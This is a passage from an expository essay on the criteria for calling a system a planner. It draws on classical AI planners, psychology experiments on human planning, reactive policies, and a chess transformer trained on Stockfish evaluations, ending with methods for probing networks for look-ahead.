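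NP-hardness describes the worst case, and planners can often do well in practice. In *Blocks World*, Slaney and Thiébaux offer a program that finds shortest plans and "copes pretty well with up to about 150 blocks". If the plans only have to be reasonably short, their 1995 methods handle ten thousand blocks in under a second.

Of the five criteria, the rule and breadth-first search both meet the guarantee criterion, but only breadth-first search meets the search criterion. With eighteen blocks, the rule still meets the success criterion, while breadth-first search will usually run out of memory before it finds a plan. However, breadth-first search works from any formal description, including one of Maya's errands, and the rule works only for blocks.

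### Does planning require a guarantee?

Suppose a robot in a hospital carries out a thousand plans a day, and 99% of the plans its software returns are valid. About ten plans a day then go wrong, and a sound planner would return none of those ten. Completeness matters when the software finds no plan. If a rescue team turns back because its software found no route, it needs to be true that no route exists.

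*Planning in the LLM Era*, a 2026 position paper by Katz, Kokel and colleagues, calls most early methods of planning with language models "unsound and incomplete by their very nature". Some prompt the model for a whole plan, and nothing prevents that plan from containing an impossible step. Others use the model inside a search, prompting it at each state for the possible next states and whether the goal has been reached. Because each call is slow, designers limit the depth or width of the search. This makes the search incomplete, since one that stops after two moves finds no plan for the three-block problem. The search is also unsound when the model's output misstates what a move does.

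Katz and colleagues recommend using a language model to write a planner's code instead, and they describe models used this way as generators of planners, "not planners themselves". People can test the code once and then run it on any number of problems with little compute.

Even a sound planner guarantees only that its plans are valid according to the description it was given. Suppose someone writes the move action but forgets the precondition that x must be clear. From the usual start, breadth-first search will put B onto C and then A onto B, with C still on top of A. Each block then stands on the next in a circle, and both parts of the goal are true. The plan has only two moves, and a verifier that uses the same description will accept it. Katz and colleagues say that systems that have a language model write the description rarely deal with errors like missing preconditions. The guarantee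 is still useful, but for the hospital robot its usefulness depends on how accurately the hospital is described.

None of this shows that a system without a guarantee isn't planning. One could argue that it isn't, because a guarantee can't be an accident. Breadth-first search has one because it keeps track of what every action changes, so its plan must come from the problem and not from a resemblance to some earlier plan. This is a reasonable argument for treating a guarantee as evidence of planning, but requiring one causes problems.

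Completeness assumes unlimited time and memory. Planners in the International Planning Competition run under limits on both, and a planner that reaches its limit has neither found a plan nor shown that none exists. If the guarantee criterion applies to programs as they run in practice, probably no general-purpose planner meets it, given Bylander's result. He makes a related point about minds, writing that "no intelligent creature has the time to perform intractable computations".

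If the criterion applies instead to the algorithm with the limits removed, it is too easy to meet. A program could list every possible sequence of actions, shortest first, and check each one. This method is sound and will find a plan if one exists. A language model could use it as a fallback whenever the model's own proposals fail the check. The combination would have the guarantee even if the model never proposed anything sensible.

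The guarantee criterion would also exclude planners that are incomplete by design, such as STRIPS, one of the first programs the field called a planner. STRIPS works backwards from the goal and commits to the first action it finds that is possible in the current state. This greatly reduces the number of alternatives it has to consider, but it can miss plans that exist. Bylander himself accepts methods that solve most problems but not all, if partial or approximate solutions are good enough for the purpose.

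Requiring only soundness would allow STRIPS to count as a planner again. It would still exclude Maya if she occasionally forgets a closing time, and people often make mistakes like this.

Two copies of breadth-first search, one of them limited to three moves, explore the same states in the same order on the three-block problem and return the same plan. Only the copy without the limit is complete, because some larger problems need more than three moves. It would be very strange to say that only one of them planned, when they did exactly the same thing. A guarantee describes how a method would perform on every problem it might be given, which matters a great deal to someone choosing a planner, but whether a system is planning now depends on what it is doing with the current problem.

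## How people plan

Everyone agrees that people plan, but we can't read a person's planning method directly, as we can read a program. Psychologists infer it from what people say while they plan, which moves they choose, how long they take and where they look. Their experiments let us ask which of the five criteria people would meet.

### Planning a day aloud

Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Cognitive Processes in Planning*, asked five people to plan a day's errands while thinking aloud, and collected 30 transcripts from six versions of the task. One version resembles Maya's Monday but is longer. The planner leaves a health club at 11:00, must pick up a car by 5:30, and has ten errands to consider and a film to see, which is more than anyone could reasonably expect to finish.

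One participant starts by sorting the errands into those he must do and those he could skip. While looking for the nearest one, he notices that several are in the southeast of the town and decides to head that way. Next he sees a cinema near the car park and moves the film to the end of the day. The experimenter points out that he has overlooked a restaurant and a flower shop close to the health club, and he makes a new plan that starts in the northwest. When he imagines buying vegetables at the second stop, he realizes they would rot while he carried them around all day. He moves the vegetables to the end and goes back to his first plan. Later, a shortcut takes him past the newsstand, so he adds a magazine he had been willing to skip.

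Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth call this *opportunistic* planning. At each moment the planner works on whichever part of the plan looks easiest to develop. That part can be a general direction for the day or the route between two shops, and it can come early or late in the plan. Breadth-first search, by contrast, works outward from the starting state in a fixed order. In the Hayes-Roths' theory, many mental "specialists" each suggest one kind of decision and record it on a shared "blackboard", where the others can build on it.

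The man with the vegetables meets the search criterion because he considers different routes and imagines where they lead, although he never compares two complete schedules. He also meets the goal criterion. He puts the film last because he has to collect the car. His goal isn't entirely fixed, though, because he adds errands when they turn out to be on his way.

He fails the guarantee criterion. He missed two places near his starting point until someone mentioned them, and he miscalculates times. He allows ten minutes at the flower shop but schedules himself to arrive at 11:05 and leave at 11:10. He makes the same mistake at the watch repairer's, arriving at 1:05 and leaving at 1:10. A verifier that used his own estimates would reject the schedule at the flower shop. The plan would still work in practice, because he ends up with 25 spare minutes before the film.

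This is only one transcript. Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth chose it partly because it illustrates their points well, though they describe it as representative. It also contains only what he put into words.

### Simulated consequences and past rewards

A person can choose well without thinking ahead, by repeating whatever worked before. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, introduced the *two-step task* to distinguish this kind of choice from thinking ahead. Participants first choose between two pictures. The left picture leads to situation X 70% of the time and to situation Y otherwise, and the right picture does the reverse. In either situation, participants make a second choice, which may earn money. The chances of earning money change slowly, so participants have to keep adjusting.

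Suppose someone chooses left, lands in Y, which is unusual, and earns money there. Should they choose left again? Give everything a value of 0.5 before this trial. A *model-free* learner moves the value of the chosen picture part of the way towards the reward, here a fifth of the way:

value of left = 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

The right picture stays at 0.5, so this learner chooses left again. A *model-based* learner uses the reward to raise the value of Y to 0.6 instead, and then works out where each picture is likely to lead:

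value of left = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53
value of right = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

This learner switches to right, because right is the better way to get back to Y.

The choices of Daw and colleagues' 17 participants fell between the predictions of model-free and model-based learning. A reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as model-free learning predicts, but the effect was smaller when they had reached the reward by an unusual route, as model-based learning predicts. If this pattern reflects a mixture of the two methods, people meet the search criterion for only part of a decision.

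Kuperwajs and colleagues report two doubts about this interpretation. Some researchers argue that more sophisticated model-free learning can produce behaviour that looks model-based. For instance, a participant could learn the habit "after a win in Y, choose right" and follow it without simulating anything. Others argue that choices that look model-free can come from simulation with wrong assumptions. A participant who believes that the first picture affects the payout in Y might think ahead carefully and choose left again.

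Some methods fit neither description. With a *successor representation*, a person stores how often each action leads to each later situation, including situations many steps away. When the reward in Y changes, they can combine the new reward with those stored frequencies and revalue both pictures in a single calculation. They use information about the future, but they don't step through future situations when they choose. It isn't clear whether this should count as considering possible future actions.

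Recordings of brain activity give more direct evidence of simulation. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, researchers have detected sequences of activity in people's brains that run through upcoming states, with 40 to 200 milliseconds between steps. Researchers have linked these sequences to planning. A slower process takes about 800 milliseconds per state and probably corresponds better to the conscious experience of planning. So people seem to meet the search criterion at least some of the time, even if choices in the two-step task can't show it.

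### How far ahead people look

The two-step task offers little chance to look ahead. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues studied deeper planning in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), using the game four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ positions in which play can continue, so nobody can work through all of them.

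A move doesn't reveal how far ahead the player looked, so van Opheusden and colleagues wrote a program that plays by heuristic search and adjusted it until its moves resembled a particular person's. The program scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth. It then builds a tree of possible continuations, always extending the line that currently looks best for both players and dropping branches that look bad. To make human-like mistakes, it adds random error to its scores and overlooks some patterns. The researchers estimate a person's depth by counting the moves in the program's best line when its settings, including the size of the tree, are those that fit that person best.

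The estimate depends on how closely the program resembles people, so van Opheusden and colleagues tested the resemblance in several ways. In games among 40 people, the fitted program predicted about 41% of the moves not used to fit it, far more than random guessing. Versions without tree search predicted people's choices less well. In a separate experiment with ten players, the squares the program visited in its search resembled the squares the players looked at. Thirty observers who knew the game could tell the program's play from human play only 55% of the time.

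The estimated depth was usually between four and six *plies* (single moves by either player), which is more than players themselves tend to report. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that the program plans the first few moves concretely and the later ones only loosely, because errors add up along a line of moves. It also often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing, which people are better at avoiding. When they added a rule for stopping early, the estimates fell. The absolute numbers are therefore uncertain, but the estimated depth increased with experience in several versions of the program. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a corresponding average of 1.78 for language models, counted directly in their written reasoning.

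Thirty people played five sessions against computer opponents, and their estimated planning depth increased by about a quarter of a ply per session. They gained about 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute about 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Planning depth also increased among 1,000 people who had played at least 100 games on a phone app.

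Psychologists who study chess have long asked how much of expertise is search and how much is recognition. *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study, treats the growth in depth as an important contribution to this question. In the 1940s, Adriaan de Groot asked players to narrate their thoughts while choosing a move. He found no difference in search between stronger and weaker players, but the stronger ones were better at reconstructing positions from memory. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that their experts also reconstructed positions better, specifically the patterns that matter in the program's scores. They suggest that recognizing patterns quickly lets a person evaluate more positions per second and so look further ahead.

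These players meet the search criterion, at least if the program models them roughly correctly. They don't meet the guarantee criterion, even for the simpler task of finding a win within their search depth, because a player who overlooks a pattern may never consider the winning line.

### Branches people abandon

People also miss good options because they stop planning too early on purpose. In *Bonsai trees in your head*, Quentin Huys and colleagues (2012) had people choose routes through a small network of states. Each state had two possible moves, and every move gained or lost points. The best route sometimes began with a large loss that led to larger gains.

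Participants thought through several branches, but they tended to abandon a branch as soon as they reached a large loss, which is called *pruning*. For example, one branch might lose 100 points on the first move and gain 140 on each of the next two, for a total of 180, while another gains 20 on each of three moves, for a total of 60. Someone who stops thinking about the first branch at the 100-point loss will choose the second. Huys and colleagues found that people continued to prune even when it lost them many points.

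Pruning can save time without changing the result of a search. The chess computer Deep Blue skipped many branches this way, using *alpha-beta pruning*, which drops a move once the program has found a reply that makes it worse than a move it has already examined. People who drop a route because of an early loss can miss the best one, because the loss doesn't prove that the rest of the route is bad.

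The participants in Huys and colleagues' study therefore meet the search criterion but not the guarantee criterion. They compare alternatives, but leave some out to keep the comparison manageable. If the goal were to finish with at least 100 points, the person in the example would wrongly conclude that no plan existed, so their search is incomplete. It is still sound, because the route they choose is legal.

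People can also search for part of the way and then rely on habit. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe one such theory, *plan-until-habit*, in which a person simulates a few steps and then estimates the rest from past experience. A classical planner uses its heuristic in much the same way. The theory explains several results from the pruning task, including why people plan less deeply under time pressure and rely more on habit as they practise.

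### People on Blocksworld

Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison with the planning benchmarks in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*. They gave 50 people one Blocksworld problem each, drawn at random from those they had given language models. The participants got the same description of the rules as the models and saw one worked example.

Of the 50 participants, 39 (78%) produced a valid plan, and 35 (70%) produced a shortest plan, although nobody had asked them for one. With such a small sample, the true success rate for valid plans could plausibly be from about 65% to 87%.

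So people fail the guarantee criterion on problems that breadth-first search solves almost instantly. Whether they meet the success criterion depends on what "reliably" means. It also depends on how failures are distributed across people, which the experiment couldn't measure because each person solved only one problem. Perhaps about a fifth of people can't do Blocksworld at all, or don't try, and the rest always succeed, in which case most people are reliable planners on these problems. Or perhaps everyone makes a mistake about one time in five, in which case nobody is a reliable planner on them.

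The large share of shortest plans suggests that people weren't just moving blocks around until they happened to reach the goal. But they may not have compared alternatives, since a sensible rule of thumb also finds the shortest plan in many small problems. The task also isn't a demanding test of the generalization criterion, because almost all adults have stacked blocks before, even though the notation was probably new to most participants.

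### The same puzzle with a different story

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and, in the small version, three disks of different sizes. The aim is to get from one arrangement of the disks to another by moving one disk at a time, taking only the top disk from a peg and never putting a disk on a smaller one.

Psychologists have made several *isomorphs* of this puzzle, which are problems with the same structure and a different story. In the one known as Monster Change, three monsters of different sizes each hold a globe, and the globes can grow or shrink. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, give the rules:

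- Only one globe may change at a time.
- If two globes have the same size, only the one held by the larger monster may change.
- A globe may not change to the same size as the globe of a larger monster.

Each monster corresponds to a disk in the Tower of Hanoi, with the largest monster as the smallest disk. The size of a monster's globe corresponds to the peg its disk is on, so changing a globe from small to large is the same as moving a disk from one peg to another. Both problems have 27 states with the same moves between them, so they would be equally hard for a classical planner.

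In *Why Are Some Problems Hard?*, Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) compared isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi, which are puzzles with the same underlying structure but different rules and objects. The hardest took people up to 16 times as long as the easiest, the original puzzle with disks. People usually solve the three-disk puzzle in less than two minutes, but take about half an hour on Monster Change, in which monsters change the size of their globes. Monster Move, in which they pass the globes to each other, takes roughly half as long as Monster Change.

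Kotovsky and Kushmerick trace the difference to working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. To check a move in Monster Change, a person has to imagine the globe at its new size and then compare it with another monster's globe. In Monster Move no globe changes size, so there is one less thing to imagine. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon had also shown people single moves very briefly and asked whether they were legal. The more things people had to imagine, the longer they took to answer.

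The extra time per move was too small to account for a sixteenfold difference. Most of the difference came from a long first phase in which people made moves slowly and ended up as far from the goal as they had started. Then, usually within the last minute or so, they went almost straight to the solution, about equally fast in every version.

Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the sudden change to what people had learned. At first, remembering and checking the rules took up so much of their memory that they couldn't plan even two moves ahead. With practice, the rules became easier to hold in mind, which left room for planning. The timing of moves supports this explanation. When the shortest solution had five moves, people typically paused before the first move, made the second quickly, paused again, and then made the last three in quick succession. We would expect this pattern if they planned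 two moves, made them, planned two more, and then made those and an easy last move. Just before this final phase, they made such pairs of moves no more often than expected by chance.

Kotovsky and Kushmerick wrote a simulation to test whether limited memory was enough to produce this pattern. Its memory had about five slots for everything it needed to keep in mind, including subgoals, imagined globes and the rule it was checking. At first, a Monster Change rule took up four or five slots, leaving almost no room for anything else. Each time the simulation broke a rule, that rule had a chance of shrinking to a single slot. Once it did, planning a pair of moves became much easier.

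In the first phase, people seem to fail the search criterion, or at least to have no capacity left to search beyond the next move. A few minutes later, the same people look two moves ahead on the same problem. Whether they meet the generalization criterion depends on the test. People eventually solve the unfamiliar monster problem, but with a ten-minute limit they would have succeeded on the disks and mostly failed on the monsters. A researcher who saw only those scores might conclude that people had memorized the Tower of Hanoi and couldn't plan.

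The monster problems are therefore a reason to be cautious about tests that change a problem's wording. Someone may do worse after the change because they relied on familiarity, or because the new wording made each step harder to check. Obfuscation is not an exact parallel, because it replaces the words themselves, while Monster Change uses ordinary words to describe a stranger kind of action.

### Paper, time and competence

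A supporter of the guarantee criterion could reply that people make mistakes when they plan in their heads in a laboratory, but could plan soundly with paper and enough time. They could write out every state of the three-block problem, as in the table of breadth-first search above, and check each move against the rules.

The reply relies on a distinction that Noam Chomsky made famous in linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), he separated *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of their language, from *performance*, their use of it, which is affected by limited memory, distraction and slips. A speaker who loses track of a long sentence halfway through still knows the grammar. Someone who knows how to multiply will usually get the product of two seven-digit numbers wrong in their head, but we don't conclude that they can't multiply. On this view, the man with the errands has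 a sound way of adding up times and slipped twice in using it.

The monster experiments give the reply some support. If people fail because they run out of memory, they should do better when something reduces the load, and practice with the rules has this effect. In *Thinking With a Mouse*, people who could move the pieces directly solved a monster problem in half the time of people using pencil and paper, so the right kind of aid can help a great deal. The psychologist John Anderson has another explanation for the slow first phase that also fits the reply. On his account, people could plan ahead at that stage, but planning takes more effort than making whatever move seems to bring them closer to the goal.

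However, more time doesn't always produce better plans. Van Opheusden and colleagues also had 30 people play four-in-a-row with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time, the players searched more deeply but didn't play better. The fitted program suggests that they also overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which cancelled the benefit of deeper search. Twenty seconds is still short, so this is weak evidence about how well people plan when they have an afternoon.

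Paper also has limits as a way to get a guarantee. At ten seconds per state, writing out all the states of a ten-block problem would take nearly nineteen years without a break. A person who gets each state right 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of writing out a thousand of them without a mistake. In Blocksworld, people could avoid writing out the states by putting every block on the table and building up from there, but there is no such shortcut for a day of errands or a game of four-in-a-row.

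It is also unclear whether the guarantee would belong to the person or to the instructions. Someone who follows written instructions for breadth-first search has a sound and complete method even without understanding why it works, and anyone else who can read would get the same guarantee from the same instructions. Most people have never learned this method, so their ability to follow it is little evidence of how they plan now. The competence of Chomsky's speaker is different, because the speaker already uses the grammar in ordinary conversation.

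A defender of language models can likewise reply that a model might plan soundly with a longer reasoning trace or a program that checks its moves. In both cases, the useful evidence comes from removing a limit. People working on Monster Change began to plan pairs of moves once the rules took up less of their memory, which is evidence that memory had been holding them back. To credit a language model with a hidden competence, one would need similar evidence that a particular limit causes its errors and that they become rarer when that limit is relaxed.

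## Acting well from a policy learned in advance

On Monday, Maya looked up each action in her table and caught her train. She had done all the thinking on Sunday. AI researchers argued in the late 1980s about whether a robot could work this way, and the question came up again with a chess network from 2024. The network is the harder case because it chooses good moves in positions that nobody worked out beforehand.

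### A stored action for every situation

A robot that follows a fixed sequence of actions can fail when something interferes. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed giving it a *universal plan* instead, which assigns a reaction to every situation that could arise. This is a policy in the sense used earlier, and a planner builds it automatically from a description of the actions and the goal. In Schoppers's example, a baby moves the blocks around in Blocksworld. If the baby puts C back on A, a robot with a three-move plan has to stop and plan again, while a robot with a universal plan looks up the new state, takes C off and continues.

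Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected that such a plan would usually be far too large to store. He allowed for compression by letting the plan take the form of an electronic circuit. Suppose a robot has n sensors, each either on or off, and only has to decide whether to act. It can be in 2ⁿ situations, and since each situation can get either answer, there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible policies. A circuit consists of gates. Each gate is one of 16 types and takes its two inputs from sensors or other gates, so the number of different circuits with g gates is at most

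16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1)

There are far fewer small circuits than policies, so most policies need a large circuit. With 60 sensors, a typical policy needs about ten million billion gates.

Ginsberg's example is stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 362,880 situations even without the baby. After the baby has moved the same block several times, a sensible person might carry both blocks over together, or lock the baby in the bathroom. The best choice could depend on whose baby it is, so the robot would need many more sensors than the ones that detect blocks.

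Ginsberg didn't object to storing reactions for likely situations, and he thought approximate policies were fine for walking or playing a video game. But he suggested that in a cognitive task, a system should be able to do better by thinking for longer, which a stored policy doesn't allow.

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the counting argument only applies to arbitrary policies. The same argument would show that vision is impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure that makes a much smaller solution possible. As an example, Chapman spent a day writing a program that copies any stack of lettered blocks. It finds the bottom block of the stack and looks for another block with the same letter. It moves anything on top of that block to the table, puts the block in place and goes on to the next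 letter. The circuit that makes the decisions has only 152 gates, yet it handles every arrangement correctly, and the 45 blocks in his example have about 10⁵⁶ possible arrangements. The program relies heavily on a simulated visual system to find blocks and keep track of a few of them, and Chapman gave that system direct access to the program's data.

### Pengi

Chapman was also defending Pengi, a program that he and Philip Agre wrote to play the video game Pengo. The player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. Kicking a block makes it slide, and a sliding block kills any bee or penguin it hits. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes the program's behaviour as "apparently planful", although the program has no explicit model of the world.

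Spector, in *Situated Activity*, compares a planner with Pengi. The planner might decide to run away from the nearest bee until it hits a wall and then kick through the wall. Pengi can get the same result without representing the whole sequence anywhere in its program, by using one rule to run away when a bee is chasing it and another to kick through any wall it runs into.

Pengi isn't a pure lookup table, because its visual system remembers which objects it is tracking. Some positions also require it to look ahead. If no ice block is in line with the bee, the penguin can kick one so that it stops against another, and then kick it again from a different side. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, say that this kind of improvising involves ideas about what might happen. But they don't call it planning, because they think the word should at least imply that there is a plan. Vera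 and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, attribute to this school of research the broader claim that planning and representation are irrelevant to everyday activity, and they dispute it.

### The same policy computed in two ways

*On the Size of Reactive Plans* (Jonsson and Bäckström, 1996) made the objection about size more precise. It proved, assuming a conjecture that most computer scientists believe, that some planning problems have no policy that is small, chooses each action quickly and always reaches the goal if the goal is reachable. A policy that always reaches a reachable goal is easy to construct if it may be either large or slow.

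The large version is a complete table, arranged so that the system can find the current state quickly. The slow version is a planner. In every state, it works out a shortest plan from scratch, carries out the first action and throws the rest away. (The plans have to be shortest plans. Otherwise the system might do something in one state, undo it in the next and never get any further.)

Two systems can have exactly the same policy even if one does no search when it acts and the other searches before every action. We therefore can't tell whether a system is planning from its policy alone, and need to know how it computes each action. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) treats the choice between storing reactions and searching for them as a practical trade-off, in which storing more reactions takes up space but saves time when the robot has to respond.

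### Block's lookup machine

The philosopher Ned Block describes an extreme case of lookup in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagines a machine taking the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person for a fixed time and tries to tell which is which. The machine stores every sensible conversation that would fit into the test. After each message from the judge, it finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It would do as well as an intelligent person, but Block thinks it clearly has no intelligence of its own. He concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour.

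Nobody could build this machine. If the judge had only 20 sensible things to say at each turn, a conversation with 70 turns could go in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe. But Block only needs the machine to be possible in principle, because he is using it as a counterexample to the view that intelligence is nothing more than a capacity to behave in certain ways.

The size objection is more useful for explaining how an actual system works. If a small system handles an enormous number of situations, it can't have a separate entry for each, so it must be using some structure in the problem, but it doesn't have to be searching. Chapman's 152 gates and the Blocksworld policy described earlier both use the structure of block stacking without search. The objection also doesn't apply to tables that are small enough to store. All 13 states of the three-block problem would fit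 on an index card, and someone who reads moves off the card isn't considering where they lead.

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine isn't intelligent but gives a different reason. He compares it to a man who courts someone by reciting poetry that a friend whispers to him. The words may be excellent, but they are the friend's. A comparable view of planning would be that whoever filled in the table did the planning.

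### A chess network trained on a search program's judgements

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network to play strong chess without searching through future moves. They started with 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. They ran Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time, for a twentieth of a second on every legal move in every position. Stockfish searches through possible continuations to estimate how good a move is, and they converted each estimate into a percentage chance of winning. A single copy of Stockfish would have taken about 24 years to produce the resulting 15.3 billion move values.

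They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict these values. The largest version has 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The network takes a description of the position and one legal move, and outputs the probability that Stockfish's value falls in each of 128 equal ranges between 0% and 100%. A simple program runs the network once for each legal move, uses the probabilities to calculate the move's expected value, and picks the move with the highest. Suppose the network gives one move an 80% probability of being worth about 60 and a 20% probability of being worth about 50. Its expected value is 58, so the program picks it over a move that is equally likely to be worth 40 or 70, which has an expected value of 55.

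This procedure compares alternatives, but it doesn't work out the position that a move leads to or the opponent's replies. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that goes one move further. It generates the position after each legal move and picks the move that leads to the position that looks worst for the opponent, which is technically a search one move deep. Small networks of both types played about equally well when trained on the same amount of data, so it would be odd to count only one of them as planning because of this difference.

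The largest network reached a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs there was 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap: people often resign lost positions while programs play on, the ratings of the two groups may not be comparable, and programs may be better at punishing the network's occasional tactical mistakes.

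They also tested it on 10,000 chess puzzles and held a tournament between several programs. Two of these, AlphaZero and the open-source Leela Chess Zero, learned by playing against themselves. Each normally combines a network with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which follows many lines of play from the current position, concentrates on those that look promising and uses the results to choose a move. Ruoss and colleagues ran both programs with 400 simulated lines per move, and also without search. Without search, either the policy network suggested a move directly or the value network evaluated the position after each legal move.

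| Program | Tree search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network | no | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | no | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, full program | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | no | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, full program | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| 270-million-parameter transformer | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
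| Stockfish, as used for training | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The transformer solves almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero does with search, and a puzzle counts as solved only if every move is correct. In whole games, however, search makes a large difference. Leela gains 440 rating points when it adds tree search to its value network, an advantage that corresponds to a score of about 93% under the usual rating formula. The transformer is about 410 points weaker than the Stockfish it learned from. Comparisons between programs are less reliable, because they were trained differently and only some of them can see the earlier moves of the game.

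Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, later got stronger play from a network designed specifically for chess. It reached a rating of 2347 by picking a move in a single step, without scoring each legal move separately, and used about a thirtieth of the computation. Scoring the position after each legal move raised the rating only to 2385. Learned judgement can sometimes be more accurate than search. In one position they describe, from a game between Leela and Stockfish, Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated the game as an easy win for itself. Their network correctly evaluated it as a likely draw and strongly favoured the only move that held the draw.

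### Why memorization doesn't explain the results

The transformer can't be a lookup table of its training data. The 15.3 billion values take up 1.2 terabytes, while the network's parameters take up about one gigabyte at four bytes each. More importantly, the network solved over 95% of the puzzles, though only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. In ordinary games the overlap is larger, at 14.7% of test positions, mostly because many games begin with the same few moves. Almost every game soon reaches a position that isn't in the training data.

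Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the network has learned an approximate version of Stockfish's algorithm. The network certainly produces values close to Stockfish's, but it might do so without following similar steps. It could instead have learned a very large number of heuristics about pins, weak kings and passed pawns that combine to give good estimates. Their experiment with the number of layers doesn't show which it learned. A deeper network could in principle carry out more sequential steps of a search, and small networks with 8 or 16 layers did solve many more puzzles than those with 2 or 4. But the network with 4 layers did worse than the one with 2, and there was no improvement beyond 16.

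"Amortized" in the paper's title comes from accounting, where it means spreading a cost over time. Stockfish does a huge amount of search once, and the network then uses what it learned from that search in every later game. The network takes 57 milliseconds on average to choose a move, while Stockfish takes about a second and a half when it examines every move, as it did for the training data. The title calls this planning, but Ruoss and colleagues write that the finished policy "cannot explicitly plan ahead".

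Sometimes the lack of a plan is visible in the network's play. Ruoss and colleagues give the example of a position where one move forces checkmate in three moves and another forces it in five. Both count as a 100% chance of winning, so the network's estimates don't favor the faster one. The network also keeps no record of which checkmate it was working towards, so it may start on one and then switch to the other. Like the policy that keeps undoing its own actions, it can make a good choice every time and still fail to finish. In real games this sometimes led to a draw or a loss. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves once all of them were almost certain to win, which means the games used to calculate the ratings involved some search.

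### Ravens that keep a tool

Animal researchers have had a similar disagreement about ravens. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath describe teaching ravens to open a box of food with a stone. Later, with the box out of sight, the ravens usually picked the stone from a set of objects and used it when the box came back. They did well in such tests with delays of up to 17 hours, and they often chose the stone over a smaller piece of food available immediately. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens can plan for the future.

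Johan Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated the experiment with a learning program that never imagines future events. When the program uses the stone and gets food, the stone gains value. The simulated ravens then chose the stone because it was worth more to them than the other objects, and they behaved much like real ravens. The simulation shows that real ravens could pass these tests without thinking about the box, though not that they learn this way.

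### Where the planning took place

One answer to the question about learned policies is that the planning happened earlier. This is clearly right for Maya and for Schoppers's robot, because a planner had already considered the exact state they are in. It isn't right for Lind's simulated ravens, because their training didn't involve planning either.

The argument is also less convincing for the chess network than it first seems. Stockfish searched from the training positions, but after the opening the network nearly always faces a new position, in which Stockfish never compared the moves for it. When a coach teaches a pupil by analysing hundreds of positions, that analysis helps to explain why the pupil plays well in tomorrow's game, but we wouldn't say the coach had already planned the pupil's moves.

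The other answer is that the network isn't planning when it chooses a move. One reason is that it couldn't adapt to a change in the rules without retraining. Suppose stalemate, normally a draw, now counted as a win for the player who forces it. A programmer could change a line or two in a search program, and it would immediately start finding ways to force stalemate a few moves ahead. The transformer would continue to avoid stalemate, because its values came from games under the old rules. It also fails Ginsberg's test, since it does the same amount of computation for every move and can't use an extra hour.

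The network meets the success criterion because it beats most people at chess and solves puzzles that require several correct moves in a row. How it chooses those moves doesn't matter under that criterion. It also does fairly well on the generalization criterion, at least if new chess positions count as new problems and new rules aren't required. It fails the guarantee criterion, as people do.

By the search criterion, the case that the system does not plan is strong but incomplete. The procedure around the network does no search beyond comparing the scores of the legal moves. However, the network has 16 layers between the position and the score, and it might follow a line of play within them. Its ratings and puzzle results can't rule this out. Researchers would have to examine what happens inside the network while it chooses a move, as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela's.

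## Look-ahead found inside game-playing networks

To look for search inside a network, researchers examine its activations, the numbers each layer computes and passes on. They have done this in detail for two networks, one that plays chess and one that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

### Reading activations and changing them

One method is *probing*, in which researchers train a small model, called a probe, to predict something from the network's activations, such as a move the network will make later. The probe might learn to work out the answer by itself, so they also train one on a control, such as the raw board or the activations of an untrained network. If the probe does much better on the trained network's activations, those activations probably contain the information in a form that is easy to read.

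As with the model that outputs even numbers, a probe's successful prediction isn't enough to show look-ahead. If a network followed the Blocksworld policy and never looked past the next move, the probe could still predict from the first state of the three-block problem that the last move will put A on B, because the goal is part of the network's input.

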